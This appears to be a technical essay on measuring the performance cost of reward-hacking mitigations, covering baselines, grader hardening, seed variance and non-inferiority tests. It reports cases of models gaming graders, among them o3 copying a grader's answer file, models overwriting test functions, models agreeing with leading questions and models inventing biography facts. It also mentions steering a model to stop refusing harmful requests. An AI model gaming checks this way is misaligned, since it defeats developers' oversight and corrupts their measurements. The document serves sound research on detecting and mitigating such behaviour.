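| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Total | 0.96 | just under 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.36 |

The detail score is the number of claims divided by 15. Multiplying its average by 15 and by the average correctness therefore gives a rough number of supported claims per biography: 2.7 for the clean model, 1.9 for the judge-monitored model, 1.6 for the unmitigated model and 1.0 for the model before training. The next table shows the cost of the judge under each score. A negative cost means the judge-monitored model did better than the reference.

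| Score | Cost relative to the unmitigated model | Cost relative to the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward, with detail counted twice | 0.78 | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Correctness | −0.21 | 0.17 |
| Quality | −0.16 | −0.01 |
| Supported claims per biography | −0.3 | 0.8 |

Compared with the unmitigated model, the judge-monitored model scores higher on correctness and lower on the total by the same amount. Compared with the clean model, its total is about a tenth lower, but it makes about 30% fewer supported claims. It writes slightly more claims than the clean model, and about four of its six are unsupported, compared with about three of the clean model's five or six. Almost none of its biographies meet the researchers' definition of a hack, but these milder unsupported claims still raise its total.

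Unlike the environment difference, this error does not cancel when a developer compares two mitigations. The best probe reduced hacking by 9 percentage points, compared with 86 for the best judge, and left correctness at 0.11. But its total is only 0.10 below the unmitigated model's, so it appears to reduce performance half as much as the judge does. A developer who ranked mitigations by this score would tend to favour those that failed to stop hacking.

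The number of supported claims is probably the best of these scores, because invented facts don't raise it. Correctness alone would give full marks to a biography with a single safe sentence. The count is only approximate, because it is the product of two averages, which can differ from the average of the products, and because the detail score stops rising at 15 claims, while the program that extracts claims can list up to 20. If the unmitigated model's biographies all had 20 claims, about 2.2 would be supported, and performance with the judge would be slightly lower than that model's instead of slightly higher. The comparison with the clean model is safer because both models average about six claims, well below 15.

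The fact-checker also makes errors. It is given only about the first 2,000 tokens of the Wikipedia article, so it counts true facts from later in the article as unsupported. When people checked 139 claims from 25 biographies, they agreed with its verdict 88.5% of the time. These errors matter most if they affect the arms differently, for example if one model includes more obscure but true details.

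### Test prompts that favour one arm

Removing the loophole from the test stops the hack from raising the score, but it can also change the prompt. In medical chat, Wong and colleagues test models without leading questions, which favours the clean model.

Putting the leading questions back would favour a different arm, because a model that always agreed with the patient would get about 50% without knowing any medicine. A developer could instead ask each question twice, once with the patient suggesting the correct diagnosis and once an incorrect one, and count the question as solved only if the model is right both times. A model that always agrees would then score zero.

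This stricter test still uses a format that only the mitigated model has practised. Suppose the true cost is 2 points and each model scores 3 points higher in its familiar format. The measured cost would then be 2 + 3 = 5 points without leading questions and 2 − 3 = −1 point with them. Averaging the two gives the true cost if familiarity helps both models equally. If it does not, reporting both results at least shows how much the format matters.

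In the coding test, the function that the model can overwrite is always called `run_tests()` during training. For evaluation, the researchers give it one of eleven other names, such as `check_solution()`. This shows whether the model has learned to overwrite whatever function the prompt mentions, and it can expose a penalty that taught the model to avoid only one name. But a model that writes `run_tests()` out of habit would no longer overwrite anything, so it would look more honest than it was in training.

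The new names have little direct effect on the true score, because the original tests determine which solutions are correct. But if the test prompts keep the phrase about a test function, every model trained in the hackable environment will have seen similar wording in training, while the clean model will not. This would give the mitigated arm an advantage, though probably a small one, which is the reverse of the medical chat case.

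Ward and colleagues remove more material, measuring their "clean environment solve rate" on the arithmetic task with prompts that omit both the solution template and the checking code. Most of the mitigated models had trained only on prompts with the template. The gradient-routed model had also trained on ordinary coding problems without the template, which might have helped it on this test. That advantage appears small, because leaving those problems out of training barely changed the method's score.

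More importantly, the template-free test favours models that still hack. It measures how many problems a model can solve when it cannot hack, but users may give it prompts where it can. The version of gradient routing without the routing matched the full method's solve rate of about 79%, but hacked on roughly 22% of the original prompts. Its honest solve rate on those prompts would be between about 57%, if every hack replaced a correct solution, and about 78%, if hacks replaced failures wherever possible. This assumes that the template itself makes the problems neither easier nor harder. The full method hacked on only 1.6% of prompts, so its range is 77.6% to 79.2%. Two models that tie on the template-free test could therefore have honest solve rates more than 20 points apart in use.

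Both measurements are useful. The template-free score shows whether a mitigation prevented the model from learning arithmetic. A developer who wants to know how many honest solutions users will get should keep the original prompts and run a hidden test on the answers. Ward and colleagues already have such a test. They call a solution legitimate only if it passes both the model's own test function and a held-out one.

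### Runs that both succeed and exploit

A success rate and an exploit rate from the same prompts can still be hard to combine, because a single run may count towards both. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes a task in which an agent must find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 took two, because it found the grader's file of precomputed answers in the workspace and copied them. The output was right, so the run counted as a success, and the benchmark's integrity monitor also recorded it as an exploit.

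The benchmark tested 13 models on tasks built in the usual way and on a hardened version. The hardened version removed files like that one, moved the grader out of the agent's reach, checked intermediate steps and randomised some outputs. The published success rates include any successful exploits, so the honest success rate has to lie in a range:

success rate − exploit rate ≤ honest success rate ≤ success rate

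The lower limit applies if every exploit succeeded, and the upper limit if none did.

| Condition | Success | Exploits | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tasks | 83.2% | 6.5% | 76.7% to 83.2% |
| Hardened tasks | 82.8% | 0.8% | 82.0% to 82.8% |
| Change | −0.4 points | −5.7 points | −1.2 to +6.1 points |

Honest success could therefore have fallen by at most 1.2 points (83.2 − 82.0) or risen by at most 6.1 (82.8 − 76.7). A rise is plausible because models that can no longer copy an answer may work it out, as o3 did on the log task once the answer file was gone. The 0.4-point drop in overall success was not statistically significant, but showing that there was no change would take an equivalence test. Apart from sampling error and mistakes in detecting exploits, the benchmark's conclusion that hardening did little harm holds at either extreme of the overlap.

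The overlap between successes and exploits matters more when exploit rates are high. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 88.5% of its runs and had no detected exploits, while o3 succeeded in 87.9% and used exploits in 11.8%. If exploited runs can count as successes, o3's success rate without exploits could be anywhere from 76.1% to 87.9%. The same problem would arise if a developer compared a clean model with a mitigated one that still hacked in about a tenth of its runs. With these figures, a measured performance loss of 0.6 points could be as large as 12.4 points.

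These ranges also assume that the monitor finds every exploit. The benchmark's author checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%, about as large as the exploit rate on the usual tasks. If the monitor did miss exploits on those tasks, honest success there would be lower than the table suggests, and hardening would have done even less harm.

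Publishing the overlap would remove the need for a range. Researchers only have to sort runs into four groups (honest successes, successful exploits, honest failures and failed exploits) and decide whether a successful exploit counts as performance. In *Steering RL Training*, excluding the correct answers that also defined a test function would cut the unmitigated models' success rate from 14–21% to at most 7%.

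A reasonable rule is to count a success if it would still be one without the loophole. Correct code with an unnecessary test function should count, because it still works when the original tests run. The answers that o3 copied should not, because they came from a file that would not exist in real work. The rule is harder to apply to medical chat. Wong and colleagues put a correct answer that agrees with a correct leading question in a separate category, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the model could reach the diagnosis without the hint or only repeated it. Asking the same question without the hint, or with a wrong one, would help distinguish the two.

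### Stricter graders that reject honest work

Hardening can also make a test too strict. If success drops under the new test, the cause might be blocked exploits, honest mistakes that the old test missed, or honest solutions that the new test wrongly rejects. Only the wrongful rejections are a fault in the new test.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses three AI agents to fix graders automatically. A hacker tries to pass the grader without doing the task, a fixer changes the grader to block the exploit, and a solver checks that an honest attempt can still pass. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, this reduced the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, given no hints, from 39.2% to 16.7%. But when the same model tried to solve the tasks normally, its success rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%.

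Blocked exploits explain very little of that drop. After a judge model removed solutions that looked illegitimate, the rates were 75.2% and 64.8%. The judge flagged five of these runs, and the researchers considered one of the flags a mistake and the other four borderline. They attribute the drop to "solution narrowing". In a task about debugging a logistic regression, for instance, the fixer added a comparison with a reference gradient. The comparison caught models that faked convergence, but it also rejected solutions that added regularisation, a common way to limit overfitting. Some of the rejected solutions may still have deserved to fail, because the judge looked for cheating, not honest errors.

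Zhong and colleagues' experiment on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, shows how badly this can go wrong. To save time, they replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution did not use the standard PyTorch function for loading custom code, so the fixer got no warning when it blocked that function. The final grader stopped every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, whose pass rates before hardening were 98% and 90%. Once the fixer relaxed two of the defences, the rates rose to 98% and 92%, and attacks still failed.

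A grader that rejects everything would give the clean and mitigated models the same score of zero, so any mitigation would appear to have no cost. Less extreme errors can raise or lower the measured cost. The Terminal Bench grader rejected about 14% of previously successful solutions. If a grader rejected 14% of honest solutions from both arms of the running example, the scores of 21% and 19% would become 18.1% and 16.3%, and the cost would shrink only from 2 points to about 1.7. If it rejected 14% of the mitigated model's solutions and none of the clean model's, the cost would grow to 4.7 points.

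A grader can reject one model's honest solutions more often than another's. Earlier in the KernelBench experiment, the grader accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Claude's. One defence ran each timing trial in a new thread, which broke programs that created their own connection to Nvidia's matrix library. Claude tended to write such programs, while Gemini usually used PyTorch's shared connection. A monitor can also change a model's coding style, so the grader might reject honest solutions at different rates in two arms of a training experiment.

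In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added stronger protection for honest solutions. Their method first moves the grader into a separate sandbox. During the loop, a reviewer checks each change to the grader, all known good solutions must pass again, and a new solver attempts the task without hints. They tested the results on Terminal Bench, KernelBench and SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. The table gives the share of individual attempts that succeeded, with no hints for the attackers.

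| Tasks | Model | Normal solving, before → after | Attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 90.5% → 92.5% | 43.5% → 7.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% → 79.1% | 23.2% → 8.2% |
| KernelBench (53) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.6% → 96.9% | 85.5% → 0.0% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% → 98.1% | 93.1% → 0.0% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% → 90.6% | 50.9% → 1.9% |
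| SETA (155) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2% → 90.3% | 69.0% → 20.2% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 95.3% → 90.3% | 90.1% → 35.1% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% → 84.5% | 71.2% → 27.5% |

On Terminal Bench and KernelBench, normal solving changed by no more than 2 points in either direction, which could be chance with three attempts per task. The checks appear to have prevented much of the loss that hardening would otherwise cause. Without them, Claude Opus 5 solved only 71.2% on Terminal Bench after hardening. On SETA, all three models solved fewer tasks, and Gemini's drop of 8 points is too large to attribute to chance.

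Two features of the study make these changes harder to interpret, because one could overstate the harm and the other could understate it. The "before" rates may include exploits, because Zeng and colleagues counted any attempt that the grader rewarded as solved. Blocking those exploits would look like a loss of honest work. The study also excluded tasks that failed its checks after the grader moved to the sandbox, leaving 155 of 241 SETA tasks. If the move itself made some tasks unsolvable, the table omits part of the harm. This is the same problem as dropping runs based on something the treatment changed. Zhong and colleagues avoided it by applying their solver check to the unmodified tasks.

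Scores from the hardened graders can still include hacks. When Claude Opus 5 could read the grader's code, 63.1% of its attacks on the hardened Terminal Bench tasks still succeeded. A model that has trained against a grader for hundreds of steps may exploit the grader's weaknesses better than an attacker that has never seen it, so the lower attack rates in the table may understate how often the trained model would succeed.

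A developer can check how a new grader changes a cost estimate by scoring the same stored answers with the old and new versions. Zhong and colleagues did this on KernelBench, so chance differences between attempts could not affect the comparison. The developer then needs to read only the answers on which the two graders disagree, and count how many in each arm were exploits, honest mistakes and wrongly rejected solutions. This works only if the model could not have noticed the change while working. Removing a file of answers from the workspace, as in the log task, changes what the model does next, so that kind of hardening requires new runs from every arm.

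## Seeds, tuning and claims of no cost

Even with a good comparison model and a good score, a developer can wrongly conclude from a weak experiment that a mitigation doesn't reduce performance. In the December 2025 coding experiments, the researchers required that a mitigated model's performance not be significantly lower than the clean reference's. But a difference may not be significant either because it is tiny or because the experiment is too small to detect it. Training fewer models therefore makes this criterion easier to meet, even when the mitigation does reduce performance.

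### Varying the problems but not the training runs

The researchers used a paired t-test over 113 held-out problems. For each problem, they averaged 30 results per arm (ten answers from each of three models) and subtracted one arm's average from the other's. The t-test checks whether the mean of these 113 differences is large relative to how much they vary from problem to problem.

A significant result means that these three mitigated models would probably also differ from these three clean models on similar problems. It is weak evidence about other models trained in the same way. If a lucky seed made one clean model slightly better at everything, all 113 differences would shift together, and the variation between them would not reveal the seed's effect.

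Suppose a mitigation has no effect, the standard error over problems is 1 point, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three runs per arm, seed variation alone gives the difference between the arms' averages a standard error of 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6 points. If the test uses only the standard error over problems, about 30% of such experiments would show a "significant" difference, instead of the intended 5%. Differences between seeds can therefore create an apparent effect, such as the advantage of perfect labels over clean training, or hide a real cost.

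*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new training method with GRPO on competition mathematics, using three seeds. With the seed from the main experiment, the new method solved 8.6% of problems at the first attempt and GRPO solved 7.6%. With the other two seeds, the new method was 0.1 and 0.5 points worse. The paper recommends reporting per-problem statistics and results from several seeds.

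To draw conclusions about a training method, the developer should count each run as one observation. If both arms have n runs and the same standard deviation s between seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the cost is:

measured cost ± t × s × √(2/n)

Here t comes from the t-distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom, and is 2.78 for three runs per arm and 2.10 for ten. With s = 2 points, the interval is ±4.5 points for three runs and ±1.9 for ten. In the running example, the patched twin's model scores 21% and the mitigated model 19%. With three runs per arm, the interval for this 2-point cost would be −2.5 to 6.5 points, so the mitigation might help slightly or remove most of what the model learned.

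### How much training runs vary

The standard deviation of 2 points is an assumption, and published values range from well below to well above it. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports 0.4 to 0.6 points for averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and such averaging tends to reduce the variation. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports 1.0 point for an agent trained on machine-learning tasks.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found much more variation when they fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between training recipes they had been trying to explain. The usual error bar for their 1,000 test items, ±3.4 points, covers only the variation from the choice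 of items.

One bad run in three is also a familiar pattern in reward hacking. In the earlier ten-seed example, four mitigated runs hacked and scored 8%, while the other six averaged 23%, so the standard deviation is at least 7.7 points. Even with ten runs per arm, the interval around the 4-point cost relative to the twin extends from about −2 to 10 points. Ten runs can be enough when all the runs in an arm behave alike. In the biography task, Wong and colleagues report standard errors that imply intervals of about ±0.05 around the best judge's 0.21 drop from the unmitigated model and about ±0.09 around the best probe's 0.10 drop.

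Using the same seeds in both arms and analysing the difference within each pair can either narrow or widen the interval. On the smaller of the two models in *The Illusion of Diversity*, a new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds. The paired interval is ±0.4 points, compared with ±1.2 without pairing. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) also treats each pair of seeds as one observation. Its gains were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, with an interval of ±1.5 with pairing and about ±0.75 without. The paired interval is wider here because a seed that was good for one method was not good for the other, and because pairing leaves fewer degrees of freedom. The developer should therefore choose the analysis before seeing which one gives the narrower interval.

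### Setting a limit on the acceptable cost

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* explains that a failed search for a difference is not enough, because the sample may be too small or the study unable to detect a real difference. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers choose a margin M, the smallest loss they would consider unacceptable, and start from the hypothesis that the loss is at least that large:

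null hypothesis: cost ≥ M

alternative: cost < M

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) bases the decision on a two-sided 95% confidence interval. To show that a mitigation is non-inferior, the whole interval for its cost would have to lie below M. A mitigation whose true cost is M would pass 2.5% of the time. An equivalence test also requires the interval to lie above −M, which suits a developer who wants to show that two patches for the same loophole are interchangeable.

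The table applies a margin of 3 points to several possible results, again with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Measured cost | Runs per arm | 95% interval | Significantly worse? | Cost shown to be below 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 | −2.5 to 6.5 | no | no |
| 2 points | 10 | 0.1 to 3.9 | yes | no |
| 2 points | 40 | 1.1 to 2.9 | yes | yes |
| 0 points | 3 | −4.5 to 4.5 | no | no |
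| 0 points | 10 | −1.9 to 1.9 | no | yes |

With 40 runs, the mitigation is significantly worse than the twin but still acceptable. A measured loss of exactly zero is very weak evidence of no loss if it comes from only three runs. Wong and colleagues' best medical-chat judge had no measured effect on performance, but if those runs also vary by 2 points, a loss of almost 2 points could go undetected with ten seeds.

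Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs per arm needed to detect a difference Δ with 90% probability:

n ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × s / Δ]²

For a non-inferiority test, Δ becomes the margin minus the cost the developer expects. With a 3-point margin and s = 2, each arm needs about 10 runs if the mitigation has no cost, about 21 if the cost is 1 point, and about 84 if it is 2 points. At 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run, two arms of 84 runs would take roughly 1,300 to 2,000 GPU-hours.

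EMA strongly discourages changing the margin after seeing the data, and rejects an "arbitrary achievable margin" chosen because the trial is too small for a meaningful one. If the trial is too small, researchers should admit that they cannot show what they hoped to. EMA also does not accept a treatment's expected advantages in other areas as a reason for a wider margin. By the same reasoning, a developer should not loosen the limit on lost performance because the mitigation is expected to stop hacking. The developer can weigh lost performance against the reduction in hacking once the experiment has measured both.

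The amount the model learns limits how large the margin can be. In the running example, training in the twin raises the score from 12% to 21%, a gain of 9 points. With a margin of 9 points, a model that had learned nothing could almost pass. Suppose the 95% interval for the gain starts at 7 points. A margin of 3 points would then preserve at least (7 − 3)/7, or 57%, of the gain. EMA uses this calculation for drugs but warns that preserving a fraction of an effect does not alone make the loss acceptable. The developer still has to decide how many unsolved problems users would tolerate.

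### Could the experiment have found a cost?

A narrow interval around zero is reassuring only if the experiment would have detected a real cost. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) calls this assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial without it will fail to show that an effective drug beats a placebo, but it may wrongly show that an ineffective drug is as good as an established one. Careless work therefore makes it easier to get a result that appears to show no difference.

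Training experiments can lose assay sensitivity for ordinary reasons. The test problems may be so hard that no amount of training raises the score, or the grader may reject nearly all honest work. A bug may also prevent the monitor's flags from affecting the reward. In the patched twin, the "mitigated" runs would then be ordinary clean runs, and the overhead would appear to be near zero, with a convincingly narrow interval. Reporting how many attempts the monitor flagged would reveal this bug.

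In medicine, the best safeguard is a third group that receives a placebo. The model before training has a similar role here, because the gap between it and the twin's model shows that the test can detect learning. This check is fairly weak, since a test that detects a 9-point gain may miss a 2-point loss. The coding experiments of Wong and colleagues provide a somewhat better one. Less accurate simulated monitors led to lower performance, and the two real judges mentioned earlier produced models 6.7 points apart, so the setup can detect large losses.

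A developer could also add an arm in which performance is deliberately reduced by about the margin. For example, the developer could randomly penalise honest attempts in another version of the patched twin, at a rate that lowered performance by about 3 points in a pilot. If the main experiment cannot distinguish this arm from the original twin, it cannot support a claim that the real mitigation lowers performance by less than 3 points.

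### Tuning, checkpoints and computing time

The FDA guidance also requires a fair comparison, and lists the dose and the timing of measurements as choices that can favour one treatment. In training, the settings correspond to the dose and the checkpoint corresponds to the timing.

Because Wong and colleagues used the same training settings for every arm, they could not give a favoured mitigation extra attention, but those settings may suit some arms better than others. Suppose the developer also tunes each arm separately:

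| | Shared settings | Tuned separately |
|---|---|---|
| Patched twin | 21% | 21.5% |
| Mitigated | 19% | 20.5% |

With shared settings, the cost is 2 points, which is the effect of adding the mitigation to an existing setup. Tuning both arms gives a cost of 1 point, the relevant figure for a developer who would retune anyway. Tuning only the mitigated arm gives 0.5 points and tuning only the twin gives 2.5, but neither comparison is fair. If each arm has its own settings, both need equal tuning budgets. *The Illusion of Diversity* follows this rule for one of its control methods.

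The monitor's threshold is also a setting that can be tuned. For medical chat, Wong and colleagues lowered the probe's threshold, which raised the share of hacks it caught from 18% to 75% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 48%. They chose the threshold on questions outside the final test set, which avoids fitting the monitor to the test. A fair reference would also have trained on the easier problems that the improved arms used.

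Checkpoint choice can turn noise into an apparent difference between arms. If a model's true score stays at 21% over its last ten checkpoints, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the ten will average about 22.5%. Comparing one arm's best checkpoint with the other's last one would then shift the measured cost by about 1.5 points. Choosing the best checkpoint in both arms removes most of this bias when the curves are flat, but it also ignores any drop in score after a mitigated run starts hacking late. Kenton and colleagues compared peak accuracies in their debate experiments, which leaves out any accuracy a run lost after its peak.

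Picking the best checkpoint also requires a true score, which a developer who hasn't discovered the loophole doesn't have. Training reward is a poor substitute. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *MLToolBench* avoids the problem by testing the final checkpoint of every run. Wong and colleagues also trained for a fixed number of steps, which they chose by observing when runs had converged.

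Runs with the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute. In the December 2025 experiments, an ordinary run took about 3 hours on four GPUs (12 GPU-hours), while a run with a probe took about 3.5 hours on five (17.5 GPU-hours). With the same compute as the probe run, the clean model could have trained for about 290 steps instead of 200. The extra steps would raise the mitigation's measured cost only if the clean model was still improving. The researchers expected that a more efficient implementation could considerably reduce the difference in compute.

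Testing many mitigations makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose 20 versions of a mitigation each lower the true score by exactly 2 points, and each is tested with three runs and a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. The top-scoring version would score about 2.2 points above its true average and appear to improve the model slightly. With ten runs each, it would still appear to lower the score by only 0.8 points. This is a realistic concern, since Wong and colleagues did 670 runs at ten seeds per condition, or about 67 conditions. Retraining the top-scoring version with new seeds and reporting only those results fixes the problem.

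### Comparing mitigations at the same rate of hacking

A mitigation can also lower performance only slightly because it prevents little hacking. Suppose mitigation A leaves hacking in 20% of attempts and lowers performance by 0.5 points, while B leaves it in 5% and lowers performance by 1.5 points. If a stricter threshold for A would also reduce hacking to 5% but increase the performance loss to 2 points, B is the better choice for anyone who needs hacking that low.

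*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) develops a matched comparison for a different kind of intervention. It studies two ways of changing a chat model's internal activations so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. One switches off selected features found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. The other, dense steering, shifts the activations along a single direction.

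They varied the strength of switching off features and of dense steering on the model Gemma-2-9B, then compared settings that produced similar rates of coherent harmful answers. At a lower rate, the model scored 0.6 points higher with features switched off than with dense steering on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 2 points higher on the mathematics test GSM8K. At a higher rate, it scored 2.2 and 4.7 points lower, respectively, a reversal that a comparison at only one strength would have missed.

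Luo and colleagues also compared the methods at the same total change to the activations. Switching off features then produced 7 to 10 points more harmful answers than dense steering, which made it look more efficient. But dense steering spread its change over every layer, while switching off features acted on only one. When Luo and colleagues restricted dense steering to that layer, the ranking reversed, and dense steering produced 3 to 29 points more harmful answers.

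For reward hacking, the developer can vary the monitor's threshold or the size of the penalty, measure hacking and true score at each setting, and compare mitigations at equal hacking rates. The reversal in Luo and colleagues' results is a reason to also use the same training problems for each mitigation. Easier problems reduce hacking on their own, so a mitigation paired with them can reach the same hacking rate with a weaker monitor and fewer false alarms.

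The matching should use whole arms, including every run, because selecting individual runs with similar hacking rates would bring back the bias from dropping failed runs. Choosing the settings with one group of seeds and measuring the costs with another also helps. Otherwise a setting may match only because its runs happened to hack unusually little. Some mitigations, such as a single inoculation prompt, have no obvious setting to adjust. The developer can then adjust the other mitigation to match, or report both hacking and cost without saying which mitigation is better.

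### Using two imperfect baselines

More runs narrow the confidence interval but do not remove the difference between environments. When no patched copy of the environment is available, adding a second baseline with different flaws can help more than running extra seeds of the first.

Rosenbaum (1987), in *The Role of a Second Control Group in an Observational Study*, analysed this idea for studies without random assignment. If two control groups still differ after adjustment for the measured features, the adjustment was not enough for at least one of them. The value of a second group depends on what researchers know about the biases they suspect. At best, they can also use the two groups to put bounds on the treatment's effect, and at worst the second group adds little.

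In the running example, the clean reference scored 24%, which is probably higher than the patched twin would score because the reference has clearer prompts. A perfect-label model scored 20%, which is probably too low if the model used screening and lost some learning to leftover hacking. If both judgements are right, the patched twin would score between 20% and 24%, so the target cost of the 19% model is between 1 and 5 points. With ten runs per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points, allowing for chance widens the range to −0.9 to 6.9 points. This range contains the true cost of 2 points, and neither baseline alone would have shown how uncertain that cost was.

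The bracket fails if both baselines err in the same direction. Suppose the second baseline is an older clean environment with similarly clear prompts, and its model scores 23.5%. The two baselines agree to within half a point, but both are well above the twin's 21%. Their agreement is evidence only against biases that would have affected them differently. A developer who suspects that the prompts bias the score should choose a second baseline with different prompts.

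Picking a second baseline haphazardly is less promising. Pimentel, Small and Rosenbaum examined the folk belief that leaving an irrelevant feature unmatched weakens hidden biases in *Constructed Second Control Groups and Attenuation of Unmeasured Biases*. They proved a limited version of it, but thought the conditions it requires were often implausible.

### How wrong the baseline would have to be

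Even a developer with only one baseline can calculate how large the environment difference E would have to be to change the verdict. The target cost equals the naive cost minus E. If the 95% interval for the naive cost runs from L to U, then:

- the mitigation meets the margin if E is greater than U − M
- it fails the margin if E is less than L − M
- the experiment cannot decide if E lies between those values

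In the running example, the naive cost is 5 points, with an interval of 3.1 to 6.9 from ten runs per arm. With a 3-point margin, the mitigation passes if the clean environment raises the score by more than 3.9 points relative to the twin, and fails if it raises the score by less than 0.1. The actual environment difference is 3 points, so this experiment could not show whether the mitigation passes or fails, although the naive cost alone looks like a clear failure.

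Suppose a mitigated model beats the clean reference by 1 point, giving a naive cost of −1 and an interval from −2.9 to 0.9. It meets the margin unless the clean score is at least 2.1 points too low. One phrase missing from an environment's prompt would probably not cause an error that large, but a different set of problems could, judging by the 4-point gap between models trained on the easy and hard coding problems.
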